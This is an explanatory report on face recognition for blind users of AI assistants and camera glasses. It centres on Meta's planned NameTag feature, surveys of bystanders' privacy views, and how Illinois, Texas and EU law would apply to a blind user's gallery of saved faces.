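Companies have since replaced all six models, and their published rules only partly explain how the new ones behave. Anthropic's guidance for developers has stated that Claude will refuse to name people in images. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* forbids content that violates privacy, including the use of someone's image without consent, but this is too general for a blind user to know whether Gemini will name a politician in a news photo. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* lists ten limitations, including rotated text, chess positions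 and counting, but doesn't mention faces, which leaves unclear whether ChatGPT will name people.

Without a clear rule, blind users have to test what an assistant will tell them, and one attempt may not be enough, as the Cornell diary study showed when GPT-4o refused inconsistently. A company could help by publishing what its assistant will describe, infer and name, and by having the assistant explain each refusal. Users would then know whether to take another photo or ask someone else.

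## Meta's NameTag: face recognition planned for ordinary glasses

A blind person who wants to hear her friends' names still has to photograph each of them for Seeing AI or an OrCam model that recognises faces. Meta has been considering a similar function, internally called NameTag, for its Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses since early 2025. The scale would be much larger, since Meta and its partner, the eyewear maker EssilorLuxottica, reportedly sold more than seven million pairs in 2025, presumably mostly to sighted people.

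### From a conference for the blind to 50 million phones

According to an internal document from May 2025, Meta planned to release NameTag to attendees of a conference for the blind and then to the general public, but the conference release never happened. The New York Times revealed the plan on 13 February 2026, in a report excerpted in Pixel Envy's *Meta Plans to Add Facial Recognition to Its Smart Glasses*.

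Meta also planned to take advantage of America's political turmoil by launching in a "dynamic political environment", when it expected the groups most likely to attack the feature to be busy with other things. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wanted NameTag to set the glasses apart and make their AI assistant more useful, according to MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026). These motives have little to do with blindness, and Meta intended the feature for everyone, with blind people as its first users.

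On the day of the Times report, the privacy group EPIC (2026) asked the Federal Trade Commission and state authorities to block the feature's release. In a March letter to Zuckerberg, published by Senator Markey's office, three US senators questioned Meta's privacy record but granted that face recognition "may offer real benefits for blind and visually impaired users".

Two coalitions then wrote letters opposing the plan. Consumer Federation of America's *Over 60 Civil Society Groups Oppose Meta’s Plan to Integrate Facial Recognition* (2026) announced the first, from 64 groups, on 31 March. On 13 April, 75 organisations signed the second, which ACLU of Massachusetts (2026) published. Its signatories, including several branches of the civil liberties group ACLU, teachers' unions and groups working against domestic violence, urged Meta to halt its plans and publicly disavow them. A Meta spokesperson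 replied that "Our competitors offer this type of facial recognition product, we do not", according to Engadget's *Meta warned by dozens of organizations*. The comparison is fair if "this type" means naming people the user has saved, as Seeing AI does, but poor for a product that would name strangers.

On 4 June WIRED reported that the Meta AI app, the phone app used with the glasses, already contained inactive code for NameTag. Meta had been adding core components since January, according to Android Authority (2026). News reports stressed that the app was on more than 50 million phones, but far fewer people own the glasses. *For Meta's Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought* (Aboulafia, 2026) gives sales of two million in 2023 and 2024 combined and seven million in 2025.

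Meta's replies were hard to reconcile. Andy Stone, who runs the company's communications, told WIRED that the feature was "purely exploratory" and that nothing had been decided, according to SmarterArticles' *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026). He also called WIRED's reporting "shoddy". *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had said the software "does not exist".

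WIRED reported inactive code for NameTag, which no customer could switch on. EFF confirmed the finding by static analysis (examining a program without running it). Meta's update of 5 June, a day after WIRED's story, removed nearly all traces of the system.

In July Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, confirmed that the company was still considering the idea. He had earlier called WIRED's report "incredibly misleading". He told the journalist Nicholas Thompson that blind people's top request was "who's in the room with me?", Social Media Today reported. He said they wanted to hear about people they knew and weren't asking for "a global central database of faces".

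As of December 2026, Meta has neither announced a launch of NameTag nor ruled one out. Its page for blind customers still doesn't mention naming people. According to EFF, Meta declined to tell WIRED whether the feature would return or what it had done with any data from internal testing.

### How NameTag would have worked

When the glasses' camera captured a face, software on the wearer's phone would have converted it into a template and compared that template with those stored on the phone. If one matched, the wearer would have received a "Person recognized" alert. Otherwise, the app would have kept the new template as "pending".

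This would have given blind wearers the continuous recognition that participants in Facebook's 2018 trial wanted. With automatic alerts, a wearer who didn't suspect anyone was there could learn that a friend had come in.

Aiming would still have been difficult, since the glasses in the Maryland corridor study often failed to capture the face of someone close by. Static analysis can't show how often NameTag would have given the wrong name, or no name, under such conditions.

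The pending templates were probably kept so that the wearer could add a name later. If she talks to a man for a minute before learning that he is called David, and the app has already stored his face, she only has to supply the name. But the app can't predict which strangers she will want to name, so it also has to store the faces of the waiter and the people at the next table. If it captures 300 unfamiliar faces a day on a commuter's way to work, it will have about 6,000 templates after 20 working days, minus any repeats. Deleting unmatched templates after ten minutes would prevent most of this accumulation and still leave time for an introduction.

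Storing templates on the phone can keep them off Meta's servers, but it doesn't restrict whose faces are included. Meta could make templates from profile pictures and send them to the phone, though storage space would limit how many. At two kilobytes per template, 1,000 friends take up two megabytes, while 100 million public accounts take up 200 gigabytes, more than most phones have free. To cover that many people, Meta would have to compress the templates heavily, send only a selection, or search on its own servers. The design that WIRED found is therefore better suited to naming acquaintances than to naming everyone on Instagram.

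### Who would be in the gallery

According to Engadget, Meta was reportedly working on two versions of NameTag. One would name only people connected to the wearer on a Meta platform, and the other would name anyone with a public account on a service such as Instagram. In July, Bosworth described a narrower plan, in which NameTag would recognize people the wearer had met in person with the glasses on. The phone would store their details in encrypted form.

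| Gallery | What a blind wearer would gain | What a stranger would have exposed |
|---|---|---|
| People met in person | Names of friends and colleagues, once she has saved them | No name, but possibly a stored template |
| Contacts on Meta's platforms | Names of many friends she has never had to photograph | No name, unless "contact" includes people she merely follows |
| Public accounts | Names of people she has never met, such as a speaker at a conference | Their name and whatever they have posted publicly |

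She could add someone to the in-person gallery by saying "this is David, remember this person", which is much easier than getting him to pose for three photos. But she would have to do this with everybody, including her oldest friends, and it wouldn't help her find someone she was meeting for the first time.

Recognising contacts would suit a user like Kate, who took part in Facebook's trial and had far more Facebook friends than she could recognise by voice. Facebook friends have both agreed to the link, but anyone can follow a public Instagram account without the owner's approval. If Meta counted following as a connection, a man could add a woman to his gallery by tapping a button, and there would be little difference between recognising contacts and recognising public accounts.

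The public gallery would expose strangers the most and would probably also give blind users the most wrong names. At one false match per million comparisons, searching 100 million faces would produce about 100 wrong matches for a single stranger. Blind wearers couldn't catch obvious mistakes by comparing the suggested profile picture with the person in front of them, as sighted wearers could.

In 2024 two Harvard students identified strangers on the Boston subway in real time, without Meta's help, by combining Ray-Ban Meta glasses with a commercial face recognition tool. WBUR's *Dox Glasses* (2025) takes its title from "doxing", which means exposing someone's personal information.

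### Is there a safe version?

The 75 organisations that signed the April letter argue that "product design changes, opt-out mechanisms, or incremental safeguards" cannot resolve their concerns. They want Meta to promise never to release face recognition on any wearable device.

Most of their examples involve people the wearer doesn't know. A stalker on the subway could learn the name and address of the woman beside him, or an opponent of abortion could wait outside a clinic and identify the patients. Immigration agents, some of whom have reportedly worn Meta's glasses on duty, could pick out people to target. These examples are strong reasons not to include public accounts, but much weaker reasons against an in-person gallery, which wouldn't give the stalker the name of a woman he had never met.

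Domestic abuse is harder to deal with, because the victim would probably be in the abuser's gallery already. A sighted man can recognise his former wife in the street without the glasses, but an automatic alert might pick her out of a crowd he had only glanced at. He could also lend the glasses to a friend who had never met her. Meta could reduce that risk by locking the gallery to one wearer, but this would require a way to check who is wearing the glasses.

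The signatories also argue that nobody could obtain meaningful consent from everyone affected. Meta could ask David whether he agrees to be in the gallery, but to find him in a restaurant, the app has to make a template of every other face in view, and Meta can't ask all those people first. Even the narrowest gallery therefore involves some processing without consent. The harm depends largely on what happens to the unmatched templates. The other diners lose very little if the app deletes their templates within a second, but if it keeps them as pending, the wearer could later find out that a man she saw today was also on her train last week, even without knowing his name.

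With the narrow version of NameTag, a blind user could greet a colleague by name while holding a cane and a coffee, whereas Seeing AI requires her to hold up a phone. The OrCam model with face recognition costs many times as much as Ray-Ban Meta glasses.

The April letter does not discuss this benefit or blind people. The signatories do ask Meta to engage with "affected communities" before deciding whether to add biometric identification to consumer devices. Blind people are clearly one of those communities, and some may want what the signatories ask Meta never to release.

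A better argument against the narrow version is that Meta could widen it later. The signatories point out that the company shut down face recognition on Facebook in 2021 because of growing public concern, then planned to bring it back in another product. After the letter, WIRED strengthened their case by discovering that Meta had distributed parts of NameTag in routine updates for about five months before the public found out. Meta could expand a gallery of people met in person to include contacts in the same way, and by then many people would depend on the feature.

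### Could Meta limit it to blind users?

One compromise would be to let only blind and low-vision people switch on NameTag, but Meta hasn't proposed this. Under the 2025 plan, the general public would get it next, after the conference. Bosworth told Thompson "You'd use it" and "I'd use it", and talked about meeting people at parties whose names he couldn't place. He also mentioned veterans with brain injuries who struggle to remember who they are talking to. Their need is much like a blind person's, so it would be hard to justify giving NameTag to one group but not the other.

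Meta would then need to find out who qualifies. Asking people to tick a box would be easy but wouldn't keep out many people who don't. If one in a hundred of the seven million buyers in 2025 ticked it falsely, 70,000 people would wrongly get the feature. That is more than four times the 15,000 pairs that Meta is giving to Vision Ireland.

A charity or an eye clinic could instead confirm that someone is blind and issue an activation code. This would stop most casual cheating, but blind people would have to prove their disability to use a function that Seeing AI provides on a phone without proof. It could also exclude people with low vision who are not legally blind but can't make out a face across a table. Someone else could also put on an activated pair. Bosworth said the function would work only while the user was wearing the glasses, but that wouldn't prevent sharing unless the glasses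 could tell one wearer from another. Blind people can also be stalkers, so the rule would reduce the number of possible abusers without excluding all of them.

Some owners would try to bypass any restriction. Android Authority mentions people physically disabling the light that shows when the glasses are recording. Anyone that determined could copy the Harvard students instead, so Meta can't prevent this kind of abuse by leaving NameTag out. But Meta can decide whether millions of ordinary buyers can name strangers with no effort or technical skill, and even an imperfect restriction could greatly reduce that number.

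Restricting the gallery looks easier than restricting the wearers. As Bosworth described it, a person could enter the gallery by introducing himself, or the wearer could tell the glasses to remember him. The second method doesn't require David to do anything, and he may not know it has happened. Meta could instead send a request to David's account and withhold his template until he accepts. He could later withdraw his consent, and Meta could remove him from every gallery at once.

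This would leave out friends who don't use Meta's services, whom one participant in Facebook's trial had particularly missed. A spoken "yes" would include them, but an abuser could fake one with a recording. The app would still have to scan everyone else in the room. Even so, mutual approval, unlike an opt-out, would answer the objection about consent for the people whose names the glasses announce.

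Outsiders could check a promise to match faces only on the phone more easily than a promise about what happens in a data centre. EFF could verify the NameTag code, and later its removal, because Meta had put the system on people's phones. If Meta moved the matching to its servers, anyone examining the app might see that pictures were leaving the phone, but not which gallery Meta compared them with. EFF doesn't want the public to rely on Meta's goodwill in either case, and calls for privacy laws that let individuals sue.

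### What blind people and their organisations say

Bosworth gave no figures for his claim that names are blind people's top request, but it fits the interviews done before Facebook's trial. The people interviewed wanted to know which of their friends were present. This supports matching faces against a user's friends, but gives little support for matching them against public accounts.

The musician Lachi, who is blind, told Consumer Reports that Meta's current glasses described people's clothes, hair colour and even shoe brands, but wouldn't state anyone's gender or race. She understood the reasons but missed those details, which she would use to find a friend in a crowd. Meta could offer fuller descriptions without building a gallery of faces, although guesses about race and gender can be wrong and may offend the person described.

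The American Foundation for the Blind was less enthusiastic about the glasses, calling them "an accessibility tool only by coincidence". Aboulafia, who leads a project on disability rights and technology at the Center for Democracy & Technology, quotes this remark to support her view that Meta was using accessibility as a "Trojan horse". She accepts that some blind people find the glasses useful and some already use other face recognition tools. She objects mainly to the breadth of the gallery. Although she wrote in August, after Bosworth's interview, she discusses only the versions based on contacts and public accounts, so her argument applies less well to recognizing people the wearer has met in person.

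Aboulafia also infers from the 2025 document that helping disabled people was not Meta's main purpose. She is probably right, but the names would be just as useful to a blind woman who can't tell who has sat down beside her. The purpose matters more for predicting what Meta would do next. If Meta mainly wants to sell glasses to everyone, it has little reason to keep NameTag limited to blind users after a successful launch among them.

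Blind people also appear on other people's cameras. A small light on the glasses shows when they are recording, but Aboulafia points out that many blind and low-vision passers-by can't see it. She adds that disabled people are disproportionately likely to experience stalking and violence from a partner. A blind woman could therefore want to use NameTag herself but fear a stranger using it to identify her.

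Opinions of Meta itself are just as mixed. Blind and low-vision people told a columnist for The Verge, in a piece copied by techyes, that the glasses had changed their lives for the better. But the columnist also found that some people resented Meta's apparent attempt to present face recognition as an accessibility feature.

Meta has built close ties with organisations that serve blind people. Besides its donation to Vision Ireland and its partnership with Be My Eyes, it worked with the Blinded Veterans Association on a training guide for the glasses, according to Techwalla.

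In Meta's *Our AI Wearables Are “Changing the Game” for Disabled People* (2026), published the month before WIRED's discovery, Donald Overton, a veteran who lost his sight in an explosion in Iraq, says the glasses can now read him the menu when he goes out to dinner with his wife. Days after the discovery, Digital Trends' *Meta's creepy smart glasses just found their best use case yet* reported on the glasses' value to blind veterans.

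Overton's evening out is a real benefit that doesn't require face recognition. A charity whose members rely on donated glasses has something to lose by criticising the donor, although these ties don't prove that any organisation has softened its views to please Meta. It would help if organisations disclosed such support whenever they took a position on NameTag.

The National Federation of the Blind, a large American membership organisation, passed 16 resolutions at its convention in July 2026, a month after the NameTag code became public. Face recognition does not appear in any of the resolutions' titles. Members may have disagreed about it or had more urgent concerns, so its absence isn't evidence that they approve.

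The members did, however, criticize Meta over Facebook's accessibility. According to the National Federation of the Blind (2026), Meta closed a simple mobile version of Facebook in November 2024 that worked well with screen readers, and many blind people found the remaining website unwieldy and unreliable. The members demanded better quality control and set Meta a target of 1 July 2027 to substantially overhaul the site.

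## People in front of the camera: what they accept and what the law requires

Most sighted people don't mind if a wearable camera tells a blind acquaintance their name, but many object if the wearer is a stranger. Lee, Sato and colleagues (2020), in *Pedestrian Detection with Wearable Cameras for the Blind*, showed Americans videos of a blind person walking down a corridor with a head-worn camera and a cane or guide dog. The viewers also saw what the camera captured and heard what the wearer heard about a passer-by. Of the 180 people whose answers the researchers analysed, more than 85 percent were happy for the system to recognise them if they knew the user. If they didn't know the user, more than half objected, although over 30 percent agreed.

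### Known faces and strange ones

The researchers put the same questions to 40 sighted people who had just walked past a blind wearer in the Maryland corridor experiment. They objected even more strongly than the online viewers to a stranger's glasses naming them, but were more comfortable with the glasses using a picture once without keeping it. After learning how much the glasses could report about them, they became less comfortable with blind people using such cameras. Most were students and none was older than 39, so the encounter itself may not explain why their answers differed from the online group's.

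Bystanders give only limited extra trust even to blind people they know. In *Up to a Limit?* (Ahmed, Kapadia and colleagues, 2018), one visually impaired and one sighted researcher wore Microsoft's bulky HoloLens headset around two technology workplaces. Another researcher gave people who noticed the headset a survey, in which they read that the wearer probably now knew their name, birthday and exact age, height and weight. The headset had not actually collected any information about them.

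The 61 people who completed the survey rated how upset they would be if someone wearing a camera learned various facts about them, from 1 (indifferent) to 5 (very upset). The average was 2.12 for a visually impaired wearer and 2.50 for a sighted one. For phone numbers, the averages were 3.55 and 4.36, so people disliked sharing them with either. Each person rated only one category of facts, so the phone number averages come from 11 people.

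Nine people also gave interviews, and almost all said they would not give a visually impaired colleague extra privileges. One worried that a sighted person might pick up the device. Several wanted to meet the wearer before the device shared information about them. One woman was happy for it to remind a colleague who she was after they had met, but found it "a bit scary" that it might give information about everybody in a corridor.

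These answers support a gallery limited to people the user has met, which is the narrowest version of NameTag that Meta has discussed, but they don't support looking up strangers. Even a small gallery requires scanning every face in a room, and neither study covered whether people would accept that.

### Where blind users and bystanders disagree

Bystanders also care about what the software reports besides names. In *Shared Privacy Concerns of the Visually Impaired and Sighted Bystanders*, Akter, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) surveyed 128 blind and low-vision people and 136 sighted people about glasses worn at a social gathering. Both groups used five-point scales to rate eleven kinds of information, which did not include names.

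| Information about a bystander | How useful blind and low-vision people found it | How comfortable sighted people were sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (expression, gaze, activity, whether free to talk) | 3.78 | 3.63 |
| Distance | 3.64 | 4.44 |
| Appearance (age, gender, ethnicity, height, weight, clothes) | 2.67 | 3.85 |

The two columns measure different things, so only the order within each column is informative. Blind people found information about behaviour the most useful, and sighted people were least comfortable sharing it. There was little conflict over distance.

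Knowing where someone is looking can help a blind person tell whether they are being spoken to. One of the wearers in Maryland said that when he hears a person talking, he can't tell whether they are addressing him or somebody on the phone. But around 30 percent of the sighted people in that study didn't want the glasses to report which way they were facing, and 36 percent of those who had been in the corridor didn't want the glasses to report facial expressions.

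Deciding what an app should say about people's appearance is easier, because many blind people don't want every detail either. One of Akter's blind respondents said weight "isn't discussed in polite society", and others feared that hearing someone's ethnicity or weight would prejudice them. An app that mentioned weight and ethnicity only on request would spare bystanders some discomfort, and most users would lose little.

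Both groups worried about errors. A transgender respondent expected the glasses to get their gender wrong at some point and give people more reasons to misgender them. Another respondent imagined the glasses reporting a weight of 400 pounds, twice the real figure. Of the blind and low-vision respondents, 24 raised doubts about accuracy, often because they would be the ones embarrassed if they acted on a mistake.

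This had already happened in the Maryland corridor, where one wearer said "excuse me, sir" to a woman. Lee and colleagues scored the glasses 0.77 for names and 0.78 for gender on a measure that counts both wrong answers and misses, where 1 is perfect. Consent to being recognised doesn't prevent these errors. The glasses may still give a colleague's name to somebody else, even if he agreed to be in the gallery.

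Blind and sighted respondents disagreed about cameras that face backwards. Sighted people were less comfortable with the glasses reporting their gaze direction when they were behind the wearer. Several blind respondents replied that a sighted person can turn round. One wanted to know how far away a person behind her was "if I am feeling watched or followed".

### Having to look blind

Bystanders can make allowances for a blind wearer only if they know she is blind. In 2016 Halley Profita and colleagues published a large survey about people wearing Google Glass, an early pair of smart glasses. *Social Tensions with Head-Mounted Displays for Accessibility* (Goodman, Jain and colleagues, 2019) summarises the results. Respondents found the device more acceptable when the wearer had dark glasses and a white cane, and when they learned that the wearer was using it to find the way on public transport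 rather than check email.

A totally blind woman's cane shows passersby that she is blind, but a man with low vision and no cane looks like any other owner of camera glasses and has to tell strangers about his eyesight to get the same tolerance. People with disabilities often avoid devices that draw attention to the disability. One of the blind wearers in Maryland said she wouldn't wear bulkier glasses for this reason, and one of Akter's respondents said "I would feel like a robot".

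Bystanders, however, prefer the camera to be obvious. When the blind person in the Maryland videos wore a sports camera strapped to the head, 87 percent of viewers found it easy to notice, compared with only 16 percent for the smart glasses. Viewers who saw the glasses were slightly more uncomfortable about being recorded. The ordinary look that attracts blind people to Ray-Ban Meta glasses also makes bystanders more suspicious.

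The suspicion has probably grown since these studies, because far more sighted people now wear camera glasses. *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics* (2026) cites a survey by the consumer site Security.org in which 80 percent of American women and 70 percent of men were concerned about face recognition in smart glasses. It also found that 85 percent of adults want a law requiring a visible signal during recording. ConsumerAffairs (2026), also citing a Security.org survey, reports that only 20 percent of adults are very confident they could recognise smart glasses with cameras.

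*Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 293 bystanders and 232 current or potential wearers in China. Only 41 percent of the bystanders and 35 percent of the wearers thought a recording light was sufficient. Bystanders also wanted to be asked for consent beforehand more than wearers were willing to ask, and the gap was largest when the wearer was filming among strangers in a gym. Neither this study nor the published American figures cover blind wearers, so they don't show how much of the goodwill from 2016 remains.

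In the Chinese survey, 72 percent of bystanders chose sound as an additional signal, making it the most popular option. Sound would also help blind bystanders, whose views on privacy are the subject of *If sighted people know, I should be able to know*. But a blind wearer who needs to hear traffic may not want her glasses to beep all day, and bystanders can't tell from a light or a beep why she is using the camera.

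Goodman and colleagues ask how a wearer could disclose the purpose of a device only when she wants to. A natural time to do so is when she saves someone's face for recognition, because she has to speak to that person anyway, and most friends and colleagues will already know that she is blind. It is much harder to tell the strangers whom the glasses scan in passing.

### Saving a colleague's face in Illinois

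The law also treats friends and strangers differently, though not always as bystanders would want. Imagine that Nora, who is blind and works in Chicago, saves her colleague David's face in a phone app. When she goes to a café for lunch, her glasses compare every face in view with those saved in the app, to alert her if David is there.

The Illinois biometric privacy act applies to private entities, which it defines to include "any individual", so it covers Nora as well as large companies. It exempts government agencies and some financial institutions, but has no exception for personal use or for disabled people. A scan of David's face geometry counts as a biometric identifier, but a photograph of him doesn't. Federal judges have let lawsuits go ahead over scans that companies made from photographs.

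Read literally, the Act requires Nora to give David written notice and get a written release from him before the app makes his template. The notice must say that the app will collect or store a scan of his face, what the scan is for, and how long she will keep it. Since 2024 an electronic signature has been enough for the release, and the definition of an electronic signature includes an electronic sound attached to a record. David might therefore be able to sign by recording a "yes" on Nora's phone, provided he has received the written notice.

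She also needs a public policy on how long she keeps such data, and she must delete David's template once it has served its purpose or within three years of their last interaction, whichever comes first. These rules make sense for a company with a million templates, but hardly anyone will publish a retention policy before saving a friend's face. An app could at least generate the notice, send it to David and delete his template on time.

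The company's duties depend largely on where the template is stored. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court held that Apple neither possessed nor collected the fingerprint and face scans that people use to unlock their iPhones, because the scans stayed on the users' own devices and under the users' control. An app maker that never receives David's template could make the same argument.

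But the people in *Barnett* had scanned themselves, whereas David has no control over what is on Nora's phone. In *Hazlitt v. Apple* (2020), a federal judge refused to dismiss claims about Apple's Photos app, which sorts pictures by the faces in them. The plaintiffs alleged that the app made face templates on the device automatically and that users couldn't turn this off. Nora's gallery is closer to *Barnett* in this respect if she adds each person herself, and closer to *Hazlitt* if the software saves everyone she passes. If the company matches faces on its own servers instead of on the phone, it will have a much harder time denying that it collects them.

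Nora also needs written releases from the strangers in the café if a brief scan of their faces counts as a biometric identifier. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a man who didn't use Facebook sued because it had scanned his face in friends' photos. Facebook had turned each face into a string of numbers, compared the string with its users' face templates, and then discarded it. A federal appeals court ruled that the Act didn't cover these strings because they could not identify people who weren't users.

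This ruling helps Nora if her glasses also discard unmatched faces immediately, but much less if they keep those faces as "pending", as NameTag would have done. Illinois courts may also interpret their state's law differently from a federal court in California.

### The same lunch in Texas

Texas restricts the capture of face geometry only "for a commercial purpose", a term the statute doesn't define. Nora's use of the app to check whether a colleague is in the café doesn't look commercial. If she sold insurance and used it to recognise clients, it would be harder to argue that the law didn't apply to her. Anyone the law covers must inform the person and get consent before capturing their face geometry, but the consent doesn't have to be in writing.

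A company that sells the glasses has an obvious commercial purpose, so the main dispute would be whether the company or Nora captures the faces. As in Illinois, the company would have a better defence if faces were matched on the phone rather than on its servers.

Under an amendment to Texas law in force since January 2026, a company can't treat somebody's picture online as consent to a face scan unless that person made the picture public. This protects a woman whose friend posted a photo of her, but a company might argue that she consented if she posted a selfie herself. Most people choose their own profile pictures, so the law may give them little protection from galleries built from social media, the kind that bystanders like least.

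### Nora moves to Dublin

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing biometric data to identify someone uniquely, unless an exception applies. The most relevant exception is explicit consent. But the regulation does not apply to what a person does "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". If Nora saves her sister's face to recognise her at family parties, she almost certainly has no duties under the GDPR.

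The café is more difficult because of the *Ryneš* judgment of 2014. František Ryneš, a Czech man, put a camera on his house after repeated attacks on his family and home. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. When somebody broke a window, he gave the recording to the police, and one of the suspects complained. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the filming wasn't purely personal, because the camera covered a public space. The court was interpreting an older directive, but the GDPR kept the exemption's wording.

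The court also mentioned that keeping an address book is a personal activity, even though it contains information about other people. Nora's gallery resembles an address book, but scanning the café is more like pointing a camera at the footpath. Unlike Ryneš's fixed camera, which recorded continuously onto a hard disk, Nora's glasses might save nothing. Comparing faces is still processing, even if it takes a fraction of a second, so *Ryneš* leaves her with a real legal risk.

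If the household exemption doesn't apply, consent from David alone is not enough. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, gives the example of a hotel that uses face recognition to alert the manager when an important guest arrives. Although the important guests have agreed to this, the board considers it unlawful unless all the other guests whose faces the system scans have agreed too. By the same reasoning, Nora would need explicit consent from everyone in the café.

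Ryneš could at least argue that he had a legitimate interest in protecting his family. A legitimate interest can justify ordinary video, but it isn't among the GDPR's exceptions for processing biometric data. The GDPR does let the EU or a member state pass a law allowing such processing for reasons of substantial public interest, with safeguards. A country could use this to permit face recognition as an aid for blind people.

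David's consent also raises a problem because he and Nora work together. Using the app in the office may not be "purely personal", and his consent counts only if he gives it freely. If Nora were his manager, he might agree for the sake of his career. Some of the people Ahmed and colleagues interviewed were more willing to share information with a visually impaired manager, and one thought it might create opportunities. Illinois, by contrast, lets an employer make a release a condition of employment. In Dublin, David must be able to withdraw his consent as easily as he gave it, so the app should let Nora delete him from it in a few seconds.

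A company can't rely on Nora's household exemption. Under the GDPR's preamble, the regulation still applies to those who provide the means for personal processing, if they are controllers or processors of the data. A company that matches faces on its servers clearly handles the data, but one that only supplies software and never receives a face template may not.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on companies. People who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity don't have a deployer's duties, so Nora has none at lunch, though the maker of her glasses could have many duties under the Act. The Act treats "remote biometric identification" as high-risk and defines it as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database. Glasses that search a café for David seem to fit this definition, even though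 they could announce only his name.

The maker would then have to manage risks, test accuracy, keep technical documentation and design the product so that people can oversee it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027.

If Nora's employer gave her the glasses for work, the employer could become a deployer. The Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a remote identification before anyone acts on it. This precaution is sensible before a guard detains a suspect, but read literally, it would also require two colleagues to confirm David's identity before Nora greets him.

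Two of the Act's bans, in force since February 2025, are also relevant. One prohibits building face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or security cameras, which would rule out some galleries of strangers' faces. The other prohibits AI that infers emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the preamble, detecting an obvious expression such as a smile doesn't count as inferring an emotion, so in the office Nora's glasses are less likely to break this ban if they report that David is smiling than if they report that he is happy.

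### Who pays

Nora and the company also face very different risks of enforcement. These are the main penalties:

| Law | Who can enforce it | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois biometric privacy act | The person whose face it was | $1,000 for a negligent violation, $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or actual damages if higher |
| Texas biometric law | Only the state attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation |
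| GDPR | National regulators, and individuals seeking compensation | Fines of up to €20 million or, for companies, 4% of worldwide annual turnover if higher |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Mainly national authorities | Fines of up to €15 million or, for companies, generally 3% of worldwide annual turnover if higher |

The largest payments so far concern Facebook's tag suggestions. Illinois users sued in 2015, and in February 2021 a federal judge approved the $650 million settlement, which gave at least $345 to each of about 1.6 million claimants. Texas sued in 2022, and in July 2024 Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion over five years. Both cases were about scanning faces without proper consent, so even a recogniser that never misnamed anyone could have led to the same claims.

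A company that makes a tool for blind people faces liability based on the number of bystanders scanned, not the number of users. Suppose 2,000 people in Illinois use its glasses, and each pair scans 500 different strangers a year, with no overlap between users. At $1,000 for each of those million strangers, the company could owe $1 billion if the Act covers the scans and the company is responsible for them. *Zellmer* makes this outcome less likely, but a small company may not want to test that in court, which helps explain Be My Eyes' caution in Illinois.

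By comparison, Nora is unlikely to be sued. David would have to sue her himself, and a café guest would first have to find out that she had scanned him. In practice, the Illinois law restrains her mostly by discouraging companies from offering her the tool.

Lawmakers could fix this without a special rule for blind people by exempting any individual's personal gallery of faces if everyone in it has agreed, the matching happens on the user's own device, and the software immediately deletes every face that doesn't match. Nobody would have to prove a disability, but the software would still briefly scan bystanders without asking them.

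### Places that ban camera glasses

A building's owner may forbid Nora's glasses even where the law allows them. Schools, courts, restaurants and entertainment venues have begun to ban smart glasses, according to Ars Technica's *As demand for Meta AI glasses explodes* (2026). The organisers of the hacker conference DEF CON reportedly banned the glasses without exception in 2026 and reminded people with prescription pairs to pack other eyewear. Other eyewear would still correct a sighted visitor's vision, but it would give a blind visitor none of the help she gets from her camera glasses.

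In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act requires businesses open to the public to make reasonable changes to their rules for disabled customers, unless a change would fundamentally alter what they offer. A restaurant that bans camera glasses therefore has to consider Nora's request for an exception before applying the ban to her. It may be able to offer other effective help instead, such as a waiter who reads her the menu. State courts and public schools have to give more weight to her choice of aid. The Act doesn't cover federal courts, which set their own rules.

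None of this gives Nora a right to identify the other diners. The restaurant can change its own rule for her, but it can't consent to a face scan on their behalf. It could let her use the glasses to read text and ask her to switch face recognition off, though a waiter couldn't easily check whether she had.

Bystanders object most strongly in places where people undress or are ill. Of the six situations in the survey by Wang and colleagues, bystanders worried most about strangers' glasses in a gym (5.46 out of 7), followed by a hospital (5.26). A blind person may need to find a locker number or read a sign in these places. She could use a phone instead of glasses and hold it close to the locker, so that the people around her can see where the camera is pointing.
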